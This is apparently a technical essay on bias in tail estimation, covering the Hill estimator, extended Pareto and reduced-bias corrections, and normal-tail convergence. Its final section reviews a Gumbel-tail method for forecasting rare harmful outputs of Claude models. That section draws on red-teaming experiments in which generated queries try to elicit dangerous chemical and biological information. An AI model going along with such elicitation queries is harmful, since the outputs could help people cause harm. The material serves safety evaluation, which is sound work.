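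Suppose a harm occurs when the score passes 577.35, so that the true rate under the formula is one in a million. An evaluator with m = 10,000 queries estimates ξ with the Hill estimator and puts the estimate into the Weissman formula. To separate the bias from the noise, the table uses the threshold and Hill estimate that the evaluator would get with no sampling error, and adds the usual 95% interval for a sample of that size.

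| Scores used | Threshold u | Hill estimate | Forecast per million | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% (k = 1,000) | 2.18 | 0.426 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.46 |
| Top 5% (k = 500) | 2.88 | 0.451 | 0.40 | 0.14 to 1.1 |
| Top 2% (k = 200) | 4.30 | 0.476 | 0.67 | 0.16 to 2.8 |
| Top 1% (k = 100) | 5.94 | 0.487 | 0.82 | 0.13 to 5.2 |

The top row can be checked by hand. Solving the survival formula for 10% gives x^(−2) = 0.211, so u = 2.18. Averaging the log ratios above u gives

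ξ_Hill = (1/2)(1 + u^(−2))/(1 + 2u^(−2)) = 0.426.

The target is 265 times the threshold, so the forecast is 0.1 × 265^(−1/0.426), or 0.20 per million, which is one fifth of the true rate.

The interval comes from the standard error of the Hill estimate, which is about 1/√k of the estimate, or 3.2%. The logarithm of the forecast depends on ξ through log(265)/ξ, which is 13.1 at the estimate of 0.426, so a 3.2% error in ξ changes the logarithm by about 0.41. Multiplying by 1.96 and exponentiating gives a 95% interval that extends a factor of about 2.3 in each direction. Its upper end is 0.46 per million, less than half the true rate.

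If the evaluator kept using the top 10%, more data would make them more confident in the same wrong forecast. With 100,000 queries, ten times as many as before, the forecast would still be centred on 0.20 per million, but the interval would shrink to between 0.16 and 0.26.

The large-sample bias formula is only a rough guide at the top 10%, where it predicts a Hill bias of −0.15 and the actual bias is −0.074. The formula assumes a small departure from a pure power law, but at the top 10% the second term adds 42% to the survival probability. At the top 1%, the predicted bias is −0.015 and the actual bias is −0.013. The formula puts the GPD's bias at the top 1% at about +0.009, so the GPD would make the tail look slightly too heavy.

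The forecast would be wrong even if we knew ξ exactly. With the true value of 0.5 and the top 10% of scores, the Weissman formula gives 1.42 per million, which is too high by the same 42%. The formula starts from the share of scores above u and treats all of them as part of the heavy tail, although 30% of them come from the lighter source. Using the low Hill estimate instead of the true ξ divides the forecast by seven, to 0.20 per million. As Beirlant and colleagues point out, an unbiased estimate of the shape is not enough for an unbiased estimate of a tail probability.

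The two errors do not stay in balance as the target gets rarer, because the error in the starting level stays at 42% while the effect of a wrong shape keeps growing. In general, according to Gösgens and colleagues, if the estimate of 1/ξ is too high by a fraction θ, the forecast at score x is too low by a factor of about x^(θ/ξ), which grows without limit as x increases.

### When the second term is negative

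Suppose instead that scores in the top few per cent follow the same formula with a minus sign:

P(X > x) = (1/3) x^(−2) (1 − 2x^(−2)).

This formula can describe only about the top 4% of a population, because below x = 2 its survival probability falls as the score falls. At the top 1%, the Hill estimate with no sampling error is now 0.517, and the forecast for a true rate of one in a million is 1.27 per million. With the plus sign, the forecast was 0.82 per million. The departure is nearly the same size in both cases, and its sign determines whether the forecast is too low or too high.

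A negative second term can arise from the way an evaluator computes the score. Suppose single outputs have severity scores with survival function x^(−2), and the evaluator samples two independent outputs per query and keeps the worse one. The chance that at least one of them passes x is 1 − (1 − x^(−2))², which equals 2x^(−2)(1 − x^(−2)/2). The −x^(−2)/2 in the parentheses is a negative second term that the scores of single outputs don't have. Its effect is small here, since fitting the top 10% gives a forecast of 1.13 per million when the true rate is 1 per million.

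Mixtures of a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed source bias the estimate in the other direction, as in the earlier example, and are a natural worry in AI testing. If a minority of queries have a heavier tail than the rest, the light-tailed majority can dominate the region where scores are plentiful and make the fitted tail too light. The sample includes both kinds of query, so this error can occur even when no dangerous kind is missing from the test.

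### Choosing k when both errors matter

In the Pareto mixture, the squared error of the Hill estimate is roughly

0.25/k + (1.5 k/m)².

The variance is 0.25/k and the bias is 1.5 k/m. With 10,000 queries, the variance plus the squared bias is smallest at k ≈ 180, or 1.8% of the sample. With a million queries, it is smallest at k ≈ 3,800, or 0.4%, so the best k grows more slowly than the sample.

*Bias Correction in Extreme Value Statistics with Index around Zero* (Cai, de Haan and Zhou, 2011) gives the general rule that the best k grows like m^(2ρ/(2ρ − 1)). When ρ is close to zero, so is the exponent, and a larger sample helps little. The table shows what an evaluator gains from a hundred times more data, and how often a nominal 95% interval for ξ at the best k would contain the true value if the evaluator ignored the bias.

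| ρ | Best k grows like | Increase in k from 100 times the data | Reduction in typical error | True coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | m^(2/3) | 22 times | 4.6 times | 89% |
| −0.5 | m^(1/2) | 10 times | 3.2 times | 83% |
| −0.1 | m^(1/6) | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 39% |

The coverage figures follow from the size of the bias at the best k. When k minimises the squared error, the bias equals the standard error divided by √(2|ρ|). That is 0.7 standard errors for ρ = −1, exactly one for ρ = −0.5, and 2.2 for ρ = −0.1. The usual interval is off-centre by that amount and extends only 1.96 standard errors each way, so for ρ = −0.1 it misses the true value more often than not.

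An evaluator who wants a valid interval without estimating the bias has to choose a smaller k than the one with the lowest error. For the Hill estimator, Beirlant and colleagues (2018) give the condition that k(k/m)^(−2ρ) must approach zero as the sample grows, which makes λ zero. The interval is then valid but wide, as in the bottom row of the forecast table, where it ran from 0.13 to 5.2 per million. Fitting the second term as well allows a larger k but adds an uncertain parameter.

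It is also hard to tell from the data which case applies. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) splits the Hill estimator's error into bias and variance for any heavy tail, but finding the explicit sign and size of the bias requires a second-order condition. Gösgens and colleagues describe a distribution that follows one curve up to the one-in-t score and a Pareto tail with a different shape beyond it. A sample of m scores stays entirely on the first curve with probability at least 1 − m/t, so if t is much larger than m, the data give almost no information about the tail beyond. An estimator can avoid understating the tail uniformly over all such distributions only if it drifts towards an infinitely heavy tail whatever the data.

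### When ρ is zero

Some tails approach their limit more slowly than any power, and for these ρ = 0. Beirlant and colleagues tested one such tail, the log-gamma distribution, in which the logarithm of the score follows a gamma distribution. The true ξ in their example is 0.5. Even without sampling error, a Hill estimate would be 0.66 from the top 1% of scores and 0.57 from the top millionth, so using scores 10,000 times rarer removes only about half the error. The bias in this example is upwards, so the forecast would overstate the risk.

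The most familiar case with ρ = 0 is the normal distribution. Its limiting shape is exponential (ξ = 0), so the Hill formulas do not apply, and it needs a more general second-order condition. Cai and colleagues use one that covers tails of every shape. For a suitable scale c(t), the scaled gap between two quantiles, [q(log ts) − q(log t)]/c(t), approaches the GPD's value (s^ξ − 1)/ξ. The remaining difference, divided by a function A(t) that shrinks like t^ρ, approaches a fixed curve. As in most work on bias correction, Cai and colleagues assume that ρ is strictly negative, which excludes normal scores.

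For an exact GPD, the ratio of the tail-quantile curve's curvature to its slope, q''(y)/q'(y), equals ξ at every depth. For an exponential tail, the ratio is zero and the curve is a straight line. For other distributions, the ratio changes with depth and acts as a local shape, the value of ξ that a GPD would need to match the curve there. Belzile and Davison explain that maximum likelihood estimates tend to be closer to this local shape than to the limiting one.

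For normal scores, the local shape at the one-in-m score is about −1/(2 log m), as Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2019) show in *Penultimate analysis of the conditional multivariate extremes tail model*. The formula gives −0.072 at m = 1,000 and −0.036 at m = 1,000,000 (the exact values are −0.082 and −0.039). A thousandfold larger sample only halves the magnitude of the local shape, because log 1,000,000 is twice log 1,000, and halving it again would take a sample of a trillion.

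In a 1928 paper quoted in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Fisher and Tippett wrote that the normal distribution approaches its limit with "extreme slowness". They also found that a distribution with a negative shape parameter fits the largest of many normal scores better than the limiting distribution does. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (2025) refines the expansion, and its leading correction again has log m in the denominator.

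The direction of the error depends on which curve the evaluator extends. Schwarzer and Niekum connect the sign of q'' to the hazard rate, which is the probability density at a score divided by the probability of exceeding it. If the hazard rate rises with the score, q is concave, and a straight line through the top scores runs above it and forecasts too much risk. If the hazard rate falls, q is convex and the line forecasts too little. The normal distribution has a rising hazard rate. (A line fitted to real data also has a rank term, which is present even when q is perfectly straight.)

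A calculation without sampling error shows how large the curvature error can be. The straight line below matches the normal curve's height and slope at the one-in-m score, and the GPD also matches its curvature. Each forecast is for a score a million times rarer than that.

| Match at | Forecast for the score whose true rate is | Straight line | GPD with the local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | One in a billion | 56 times too high | 430 times too low |
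| One in a million | One in a trillion | 13 times too high | 3 times too low |

Matching the curvature improves the fit near the threshold. Lugrin and colleagues report that, for the distribution of the largest of m normal scores, using the local shape reduces the error from order 1/log m to order 1/(log m)². Far beyond the data, however, matching the curvature can make the estimate worse. The GPD fitted at the one-in-1,000 score has a negative shape, which gives it an upper limit at a score of 6.7, while the normal distribution has no upper limit. The normal distribution's local shape moves closer to zero at higher scores, but the GPD's shape stays fixed at −0.082. Belzile and Davison warn that extrapolation far beyond the data is inevitably biased for this reason. Starting the extrapolation from the one-in-a-million score greatly reduces the GPD's error, but the straight line still overstates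 the rate more than tenfold.

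## Correcting the bias and what the correction costs

Raising the threshold reduces second-order bias by discarding the scores that cause it. An evaluator can instead keep those scores and fit a curve that allows for their departure from a Pareto tail, but estimating the curve's extra parameters adds noise to the forecast.

### The extended Pareto distribution

In 2009, Beirlant and colleagues proposed the extended Pareto distribution for the ratio of a high score to the threshold:

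P(X/u > y | X > u) ≈ [y(1 + δ − δy^τ)]^(−1/ξ), for y > 1.

Setting δ to zero gives the ordinary Pareto tail. Otherwise, the factor in round brackets is 1 at the threshold and approaches 1 + δ as the score increases, at a speed that depends on τ = ρ/ξ. If δ is positive, the curve falls faster than a Pareto tail just above the threshold and then settles into a Pareto tail at a lower level. The value of δ is close to a(m/k), the relative departure at the threshold, so it shrinks as the threshold rises. The ordinary Pareto approximation has an error of the same order as δ, while the extended one has an error of smaller order.

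A GPD with positive ξ is the special case τ = −1. The extended distribution lets the departure fade at other rates.

Fitting the curve starts with ρ. Caeiro, Gomes and Pestana (2005), in *Direct Reduction of Bias of the Classical Hill Estimator*, describe a widely used estimator that relies on the log ratios log(X_i/u). If the tail is exactly Pareto, these have an exponential distribution with mean ξ, which gives three ways to estimate ξ:

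- the average log ratio, which is the Hill estimate
- the square root of half the average squared log ratio
- the cube root of a sixth of the average cubed log ratio

A second term in the tail makes the three estimates disagree. Let T be the difference between the logarithms of the top two estimates in the list, divided by the difference between the logarithms of the bottom two. In large samples T depends only on ρ, and solving for ρ gives

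ρ̂ = −|3(T − 1)/(T − 3)|.

If the tail is close to Pareto, both differences are close to zero and T is mostly noise.

The evaluator then estimates δ from E, the average of (X_i/u)^(ρ/H), where H is the Hill estimate. For an exact Pareto tail, E would be about 1/(1 − ρ), so any difference from that value is evidence of a second term:

δ̂ = H × (1 − 2ρ)(1 − ρ)³/ρ⁴ × [E − 1/(1 − ρ)].

The last step subtracts the estimated bias from the Hill estimate:

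ξ̂ = H − δ̂ρ/(1 − ρ).

### Why the right shape is not enough

In the earlier mixture of two Pareto tails, the true rate was one per million, but the forecast from the top 10% of scores was 1.42 per million even with the true ξ of 0.5. Including δ, which is 0.211 at that threshold, divides the forecast by 1.211², or 1.47, and gives 0.97 per million. The remaining 3% error arises because the extended Pareto distribution is accurate only for small δ.

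Beirlant and colleagues prove two theorems that explain when δ matters in the tail formula. One covers targets that stay a fixed number of times rarer than the threshold as the sample grows. If the target is kR times rarer, and the estimate of ξ is unbiased, leaving out δ makes the forecast too high by a fraction of about

(δ/ξ)(1 − (kR)^ρ).

In the mixture, this error is 21% for a target twice as rare as the threshold, 38% for one ten times as rare, and almost the full 42% for the one-in-a-million target. It shrinks no faster than the sampling error, so more data does not make it negligible by comparison.

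The other theorem covers targets that become ever rarer relative to the threshold. The effect of an error in ξ then grows with log(kR), while the effect of leaving out δ levels off at δ/ξ. Eventually, leaving δ out of the tail formula makes no practical difference, although the evaluator still needs δ to remove the bias from ξ. δ still matters in the tail formula for the mixture, even though the target is 100,000 times rarer than the threshold. Leaving it out causes an error of 42%, compared with a standard error of about 70% for the corrected forecast.

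### The price of an extra parameter

When ρ is known, the standard error of the corrected estimate of ξ is (1 − ρ)/|ρ| times that of the Hill estimate. In the mixture, where ρ = −1, the factor is 2, so a corrected estimate from 1,000 scores is as precise as a Hill estimate from 250.

The evaluator must also estimate δ. Applying the formulas above to the top 10% of the mixture, with ρ = −1 and no sampling error, gives δ = 0.107 and ξ = 0.479. The resulting forecast is 0.71 per million, far better than the uncorrected 0.20 but below the 0.97 obtained with the true parameters. The formulas are approximations for small δ, and here their estimate of δ is only half the true value.

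For a sample of 10,000 queries, the 95% interval around 0.71 would run from about 0.17 to 3.0 per million. The ordinary Hill method, using only the top 2% of scores, gave 0.67, with an interval from 0.16 to 2.8. In this example, correcting the bias and raising the threshold give almost the same forecast.

A different version of the curve, y^(−1/ξ)[1 + δ(y^τ − 1)], from a 2018 paper by Beirlant and colleagues, matches this mixture exactly. Here δ is 0.297, the lighter source's share of the scores above the threshold. A maximum likelihood fit with ρ = −1 would be centred on the true rate in large samples, with an interval from about 0.25 to 4.0 per million at k = 1,000. An evaluator with real scores would not know in advance which version fits better.

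### Simulations and insurance claims

Beirlant and colleagues compared the extended Pareto, GPD and Hill estimates of ξ on 10,000 simulated samples of 1,000 observations from each of four distributions. They estimated ρ from the data and tried every k up to 500. For three of the distributions, theory gives the following large-sample variances, multiplied by k:

| Distribution | ξ | ρ | Hill | Extended Pareto | GPD |
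|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| Pareto mixture | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |

The Hill estimate has the lowest variance but is biased in all three cases. The extended Pareto estimate has a lower variance than the GPD estimate whenever |ρ| is greater than ξ, so an evaluator who would otherwise use a GPD may reduce both bias and variance by switching to it. In the simulations, the mixture severely biased the Hill and GPD estimates but affected the extended Pareto estimate much less. The fourth distribution, the log-gamma, has ρ = 0 and so violates the method's assumptions. Beirlant and colleagues judged that the extended Pareto estimate still performed reasonably well on it compared with the other two.

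They also analysed 371 car insurance claims of at least €1.2 million, which several European insurers had recorded between 1988 and 2001, to estimate the probability that such a claim exceeds €7 million. As k varied, the Hill and GPD estimates moved much more than the extended Pareto estimates, which stayed near 0.3 for ξ and 0.75% for the probability. Three of the 371 claims (0.81%) exceeded €7 million.

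The stability is useful because it makes the evaluator's answer depend less on an arbitrary choice of threshold. The agreement with the observed share is weak evidence of accuracy, because a count of three is consistent with true rates from about 0.2% to 2.4% and the analysis did not extrapolate beyond the largest claim.

### Lighter tails and other kinds of departure

The extended Pareto distribution requires a heavy tail. The 2018 paper by Beirlant and colleagues extends the correction to any tail with ξ above −1/2, which includes exponential tails and many bounded ones. If G(y) is the GPD's probability that an exceedance is larger than y, the extended version is

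P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ G(y)[1 + δB(G(y))].

The function B describes how the departure changes along the tail. In the parametric version, the formula for B comes from second-order theory, and ρ now describes the approach to a GPD instead of a Pareto tail. The correction again multiplies the standard error of ξ by (1 − ρ)/|ρ|, but the GPD's standard error is larger to begin with.

Real scores may not follow that formula, so the paper also offers semiparametric versions, which keep the GPD but use the data to estimate how the scores depart from it. The analyst first fits an ordinary GPD and converts each exceedance y into the fitted probability G(y). If the GPD were correct, these probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The analyst fits a smooth curve to their actual distribution using Bernstein polynomials, a flexible family, then re-estimates the GPD's parameters with that curve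 in place. The analyst repeats these steps until the fit stops improving, and can then use the resulting curve directly or take the shape of B from it and estimate δ separately.

The flexible versions require choosing a polynomial degree and sometimes, separately, how many scores to use for B. Beirlant and colleagues choose the settings that make the estimates of ξ vary least as k changes. A flat plot is then partly a result of that selection, so it is less reassuring than a flat plot from a method with no settings.

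They tested the methods on samples of 200 from six distributions. Among the corrections based on the GPD, the parametric version generally did best, and the version that learned B from the data improved less on the ordinary fit. When ρ was zero, learning B from the data gave almost the same estimates as no correction. The target probabilities were 0.003 and 0.005, so a sample of 200 would contain about 0.6 events on average at the rarer level. The extrapolation ratio R was at most 1.7, compared with 2.5 million in the ChatGPT example.

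Winter rainfall at Mont-Aigoual in France, recorded from 1976 to 2015, shows how a stable estimate can mislead. The version that learned B gave two levels of ξ, about 0.4 at lower thresholds and close to zero near the top of the data. The version that used the smooth curve directly gave a very stable estimate of 0.2. Its fitted curve for the whole dataset had a correlation of 0.997 with the data on a diagnostic plot, but it missed the change near the top. Its estimated probability of exceeding the largest observation was 0.003, compared with 0.002 when the other version was estimated from the highest values. Much further beyond the data, the gap between forecasts using ξ = 0.2 and ξ = 0 would be far larger.

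### Correcting the Hill estimate directly

If the only goal is a better estimate of ξ, the evaluator can skip the extended curve and remove the leading bias from the Hill estimate. Gösgens and colleagues study the version that subtracts the bias when its size is known. Caeiro and colleagues estimate its size and use

ξ̂ = H(1 − x), where x = β(m/k)^ρ/(1 − ρ).

The parameter β measures the size of the second term. In the mixture, β is −6, so x is −0.3 at the top 10%, and the correction raises the Hill estimate from 0.426 to 0.554. The true value is 0.5, so the correction overshoots but still reduces the error by about a quarter. At the top 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.501.

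The advantage of this approach is that it need not increase the variance. The evaluator estimates β and ρ from many more scores than the k used for ξ, so in large samples their errors add almost nothing. The next table shows how many times larger than the Hill estimate's standard error the corrected one is, depending on which parameters come from the top k scores:

| ρ | ξ only | ξ and β | ξ, β and ρ |
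|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 11 | 121 |

Estimating everything from the top k scores can still be worthwhile if the bias is large. Brahimi, Meraghni and colleagues (2012) did this in *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution* to estimate the mean of losses with infinite variance. In 200 simulated samples of 500 losses each, with a true mean of 2.68, the correction reduced the bias from 0.69 to 0.41.

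Caeiro and colleagues simulated 50,000 samples from each of seven distributions to measure the gain from the low-variance correction. For four of those distributions and samples of 1,000, the table shows the Hill estimate's typical error divided by the corrected estimate's. A value above 1 means the corrected estimate had the smaller error.

| Distribution | ρ | Both at the Hill estimate's best k | Each at its own best k |
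|---|---|---|---|
| Burr | −0.5 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| Burr | −1 | 1.21 | 2.94 |
| Fréchet | −1 | 1.12 | 1.67 |
| Burr | −2 | 1.10 | 1.21 |

The gains in the last column are harder to achieve with real data, because finding the best k in a simulation requires the true ξ. In 2005, Caeiro and colleagues had no method for estimating the best k of a corrected estimator from data. At the Hill estimate's best k, which existing methods can estimate, the correction reduced the error by only 9% to 18%, except in one case, a Student t distribution with ρ = −2 and only 200 observations, where it increased the error.

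*Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators* (Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes, 2026) compares this correction with newer variants. Some variants replace the average log ratio in the Hill estimator with other kinds of mean, which have a tuning parameter. The nonlinear ones also replace the factor 1 − x with 2 − e^x, which is lower by about x²/2 when x is small. This replacement leaves the large-sample variance unchanged and helps when the linear correction leaves the estimate of ξ too high. In the mixture, it lowers the corrected Hill estimate from 0.554 to 0.536.

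The comparison used 2,500 simulated samples at each of seven sizes from 50 to 5,000. These are the typical errors in ξ for samples of 1,000, with each estimator at its own best k:

| Distribution | True ξ | Hill | Corrected Hill | Best linear variant | Best nonlinear variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| Burr | 1 | 0.138 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| GPD | 1 | 0.111 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |
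| Student t, absolute values | 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.024 |

Most of the improvement comes from the basic correction. The nonlinear variants improve the estimates further for the Burr and Student t distributions but do worse than the linear ones for the other two. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues cite earlier work showing that no class of corrected estimators is best everywhere. All four distributions have ρ between −1 and −0.8, so the simulations do not cover the slow tails where bias is hardest to remove. In a separate theoretical comparison, the advantage of the new variants tends to shrink as ρ approaches zero.

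In their analysis of 5,844 daily flows of the River Whiteadder in Britain, the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.475 to 0.565 depending on the correction, while the reported standard errors were between 0.009 and 0.020. Those standard errors do not include the disagreement between methods, and their formula does not account for the clustering of high flows. The method that gave the highest estimate used 5,101 of the 5,844 days, so most of its data came from outside the tail.

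### When a higher threshold works as well

Correcting the bias adds variance, so a corrected estimate needs more scores than an uncorrected one to be equally accurate. If the evaluator knows ρ and estimates δ from the top k scores, the corrected estimate matches the accuracy of the Hill estimate at its best threshold when it uses 2.7 times as many scores for ρ = −1, 4.5 times as many for ρ = −0.5, and 20 times as many for ρ = −0.1. Using more scores means lowering the threshold, and the correction helps only if the second-order formula still describes the scores at the lower threshold.

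In the mixture, the Hill estimate's typical error at its best k (about 180 of 10,000 scores) is 0.046. A corrected estimate from the top 500 scores has the same typical error but much less bias. Its nominal 95% interval would contain the true ξ about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for the Hill interval. Using the top 1,000 scores reduces the typical error to 0.038. With the top 100, the correction makes the estimate worse, because it removes a bias of 0.013 but doubles a standard error of 0.05.

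*Reducing bias and MSE in estimation of heavy tails* (Maribe, Verster and Beirlant, 2016) proposes a Bayesian method whose prior for δ is centred on zero and narrows as the threshold rises. With few scores, the result stays close to the Hill estimate, and with many it approaches the extended Pareto estimate. In 1,000 simulated samples of 500 from each of three distributions, the method gave the most accurate estimates of a one-in-500 probability at every threshold. However, the prior's width depends on an assumption about the size of the second term. For the top 10% of the mixture, the prior would have a standard deviation of 0.1, while the true δ is 0.211, so it would prevent much of the needed correction.

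A poor estimate of ρ can introduce more error than the original bias. Caeiro and colleagues recommend estimating ρ from the top 8,602 scores in a sample of 10,000. On that much of the mixture, their estimator gives ρ = −0.15 even without sampling error, because the second-order formula for small departures does not hold that far below the highest scores. Using only the top 1% of scores would give −0.94, but the three estimates of ξ that the estimator compares would then differ by less than 2%, while each has a standard error of at least 10%.

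The next table shows how the choice of ρ changes the extended Pareto forecast from the top 10% of the mixture, again without sampling error. The true rate is one per million.

| Value of ρ used | Estimate of ξ | Forecast per million |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| −0.15 | 0.66 | 5.4 |

With ρ = −0.15, the correction turns a forecast five times too low into one five times too high. More data would reduce the error in ρ very slowly. At the convergence rate Caeiro and colleagues give, increasing the sample from 10,000 to a billion scores would reduce it by only about 30% when the true ρ is −1.

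Some statisticians therefore restrict ρ or do not estimate it. Maribe and colleagues never use a value closer to zero than −0.5. *Bias-reduced extreme quantiles estimators of Weibull-tail distributions* (2011), which covers a different class of tails, sets ρ to −1 because ρ is hard to estimate. When Maribe and colleagues fixed ρ at −1 for a distribution where it is −0.75, the error increased at low thresholds, but the results changed little overall. An evaluator can also repeat the forecast with several values of ρ and report the range.

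Restricting ρ limits the damage from a bad estimate, but the correction still fails when the true ρ is close to zero. If ρ is −0.1, the formula for δ multiplies the difference between E and its Pareto value by about 16,000 times the Hill estimate, so even small errors in E become large errors in δ. Setting ρ to −0.5 avoids this but removes only part of the bias. For the log-gamma distribution, whose true shape is 0.5, the Hill estimate based on the top 1% of scores is 0.66. Correcting it with ρ = −0.5 lowers it only to 0.61 and roughly triples the standard error. With 10,000 queries, the extra noise outweighs the reduction in bias. With a million, the correction improves the estimate, but its 95% interval, about 0.57 to 0.65, would still miss the true value.

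## Forecasting rare language-model behaviour from the worst test queries

Estimating the shape of a tail and correcting the estimate for bias usually takes hundreds of high scores. Jones and colleagues can forecast from the top ten because they assume the shape instead of estimating it. After transforming the elicitation probabilities, they treat the upper tail as exponential. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the maximum of many such scores approaches. In February 2025 they published tests of it on several of Anthropic's Claude models, all released in 2024.

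### From ten scores to a forecast

The evaluator first measures the elicitation probability p of every test query. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability that the model gives one fixed harmful answer, word for word. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the fixed answer's tokens gives the answer's exact probability in a single pass, however small it is. This method doesn't count other wordings of the same answer.

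The evaluator then converts each probability to an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has −1.5, 50% has 0.4 and 99% has 4.6. The score rises without limit as the probability approaches 1.

Next, the evaluator ranks the scores and gives the i-th highest an estimated survival probability of i/(m + 1). (Schwarzer and Niekum inferred this formula from one of the original graphs, since the text gives none.) An ordinary least squares regression on the ten highest scores then fits the line

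log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ and the slope a is negative. At the one-in-N score Q(N), the survival probability is 1/N, so −log N = aQ(N) + b and

Q(N) = −(log N + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this equation with a minus sign before b, but that sign does not follow from the line above it. The last step turns the score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(N))).

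Suppose the regression on 1,000 test queries gives a = −4.605 and b = −18.42. The forecasts are then:

| Queries N | One-in-N score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.0 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 million | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 55% |

Each tenfold increase in N adds 0.5 to the score and divides −log p by 1.65, so −log p follows a power law in N. With the sign as printed, the score for N = 1,000 would be 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.6%, but the worst of the 1,000 test queries scored around −2.5.

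### A tail with its shape fixed at zero

On the fitted line, raising any threshold by y multiplies the survival probability by e^(ay). Exceedances therefore have an exponential distribution with scale σ = −1/a, which is the GPD with ξ = 0. The Gumbel-tail method is thus a form of peaks over threshold, applied to the elicitation score with k = 10 and the shape fixed at zero. It estimates both the slope and the height of the line by least squares, whereas the usual fit estimates the scale by maximum likelihood and sets the height from the share of scores above u.

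With only ten exceedances, a maximum likelihood estimate of ξ would have a standard error of about 0.32 if the true value were near zero, which is a good reason to fix ξ. In the example above, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 1.1% with ξ fixed at zero. With the same threshold and scale, setting ξ to −0.3 lowers the forecast to 2 in 100,000, and setting it to 0.3 raises the forecast to 88%. Fixing ξ at zero removes this source of noise, but if the true shape is different, the forecast has a bias that we are very unlikely to detect from ten scores.

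Jones and colleagues support the choice of zero partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, in which the log of a model's average loss falls roughly linearly with the log of the training computation. The loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. They compare drawing more queries and keeping the worst to taking more training steps. If the comparison holds, the worst query's elicitation score should rise linearly with log N.

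The analogy is weak because independent queries do not build on previous ones the way training steps do. It is more useful as a hypothesis about the data than as a reason to trust a long forecast.

They also appeal to extreme value theory, but the theory alone does not determine which of its three limiting shapes applies to elicitation scores. If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution exactly, a straight line approximates the survival probability with an error of about 5% at the top tenth of scores and 0.5% at the top hundredth. Jones and colleagues argue that the straight line also applies to other scores once their maximum approximately follows a Gumbel distribution.

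A Gumbel distribution can describe typical values of the maximum well but much rarer values poorly. The maximum of normal scores also approaches a Gumbel distribution, yet in the earlier calculation, a straight line that matched the normal curve at the one-in-1,000 score overstated a one-in-a-billion rate by a factor of 56.

This matters for the experiments because their baseline assumes normally distributed elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues call it the log-normal method, since −log p then has a log-normal distribution. It fits a normal distribution to the mean and standard deviation of all m scores, then calculates the expected maximum of N draws from it. This method and the extrapolation from the worst queries both have a limiting shape of zero, but they differ in which scores they use and in whether they treat the tail as already straight.

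### Three forecasts from one line

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the N deployment queries. Its forecast is the one-in-N elicitation probability, as in the table above.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level τ. To forecast it, the evaluator converts τ to an elicitation score and reads the survival probability off the line. For τ = 50% in the example, the forecast is about one query in 540 million. Behaviour frequency excludes queries that produce the behaviour only occasionally.

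Aggregate risk includes those occasional failures. If the model gives one random output to each query, the probability of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N).

If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of three in a million, their aggregate risk is 95%, although their worst-query risk is tiny. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate N queries. They draw most of the elicitation probabilities from the test results and take values that occur less often than once in m queries from the fitted line.

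Aggregate risk is most closely related to the harm rate, h. Its average over random sets of N queries is 1 − (1 − h)^N, so a forecast of one gives a forecast of the other. The harm rate does not determine worst-query risk, because populations with the same harm rate can have very different worst queries.

### Tests on dangerous information

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries on each topic to draw out harmful information. The researchers removed queries that already contained a key term from the answer, then measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

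To test worst-query forecasts, they split the queries into separate evaluation and deployment sets, with m between 100 and 1,000 and N between 10,000 and 90,000. Their main measure was the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual value, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten in either direction. These are the average errors for some of the sizes:

| Test queries m | Gumbel-tail, N = 10,000 | Gumbel-tail, N = 50,000 | Gumbel-tail, N = 90,000 | Log-normal, N = 10,000 | Log-normal, N = 50,000 | Log-normal, N = 90,000 |
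|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.16 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.72 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.43 | 2.10 | 2.23 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

Averaged over all sizes, the error was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal baseline, or factors of about 50 and 240. With 100 test queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the two methods were about equally accurate. More test queries helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline, perhaps because the top ten of 1,000 scores lie deeper in the tail than the top ten of 100.

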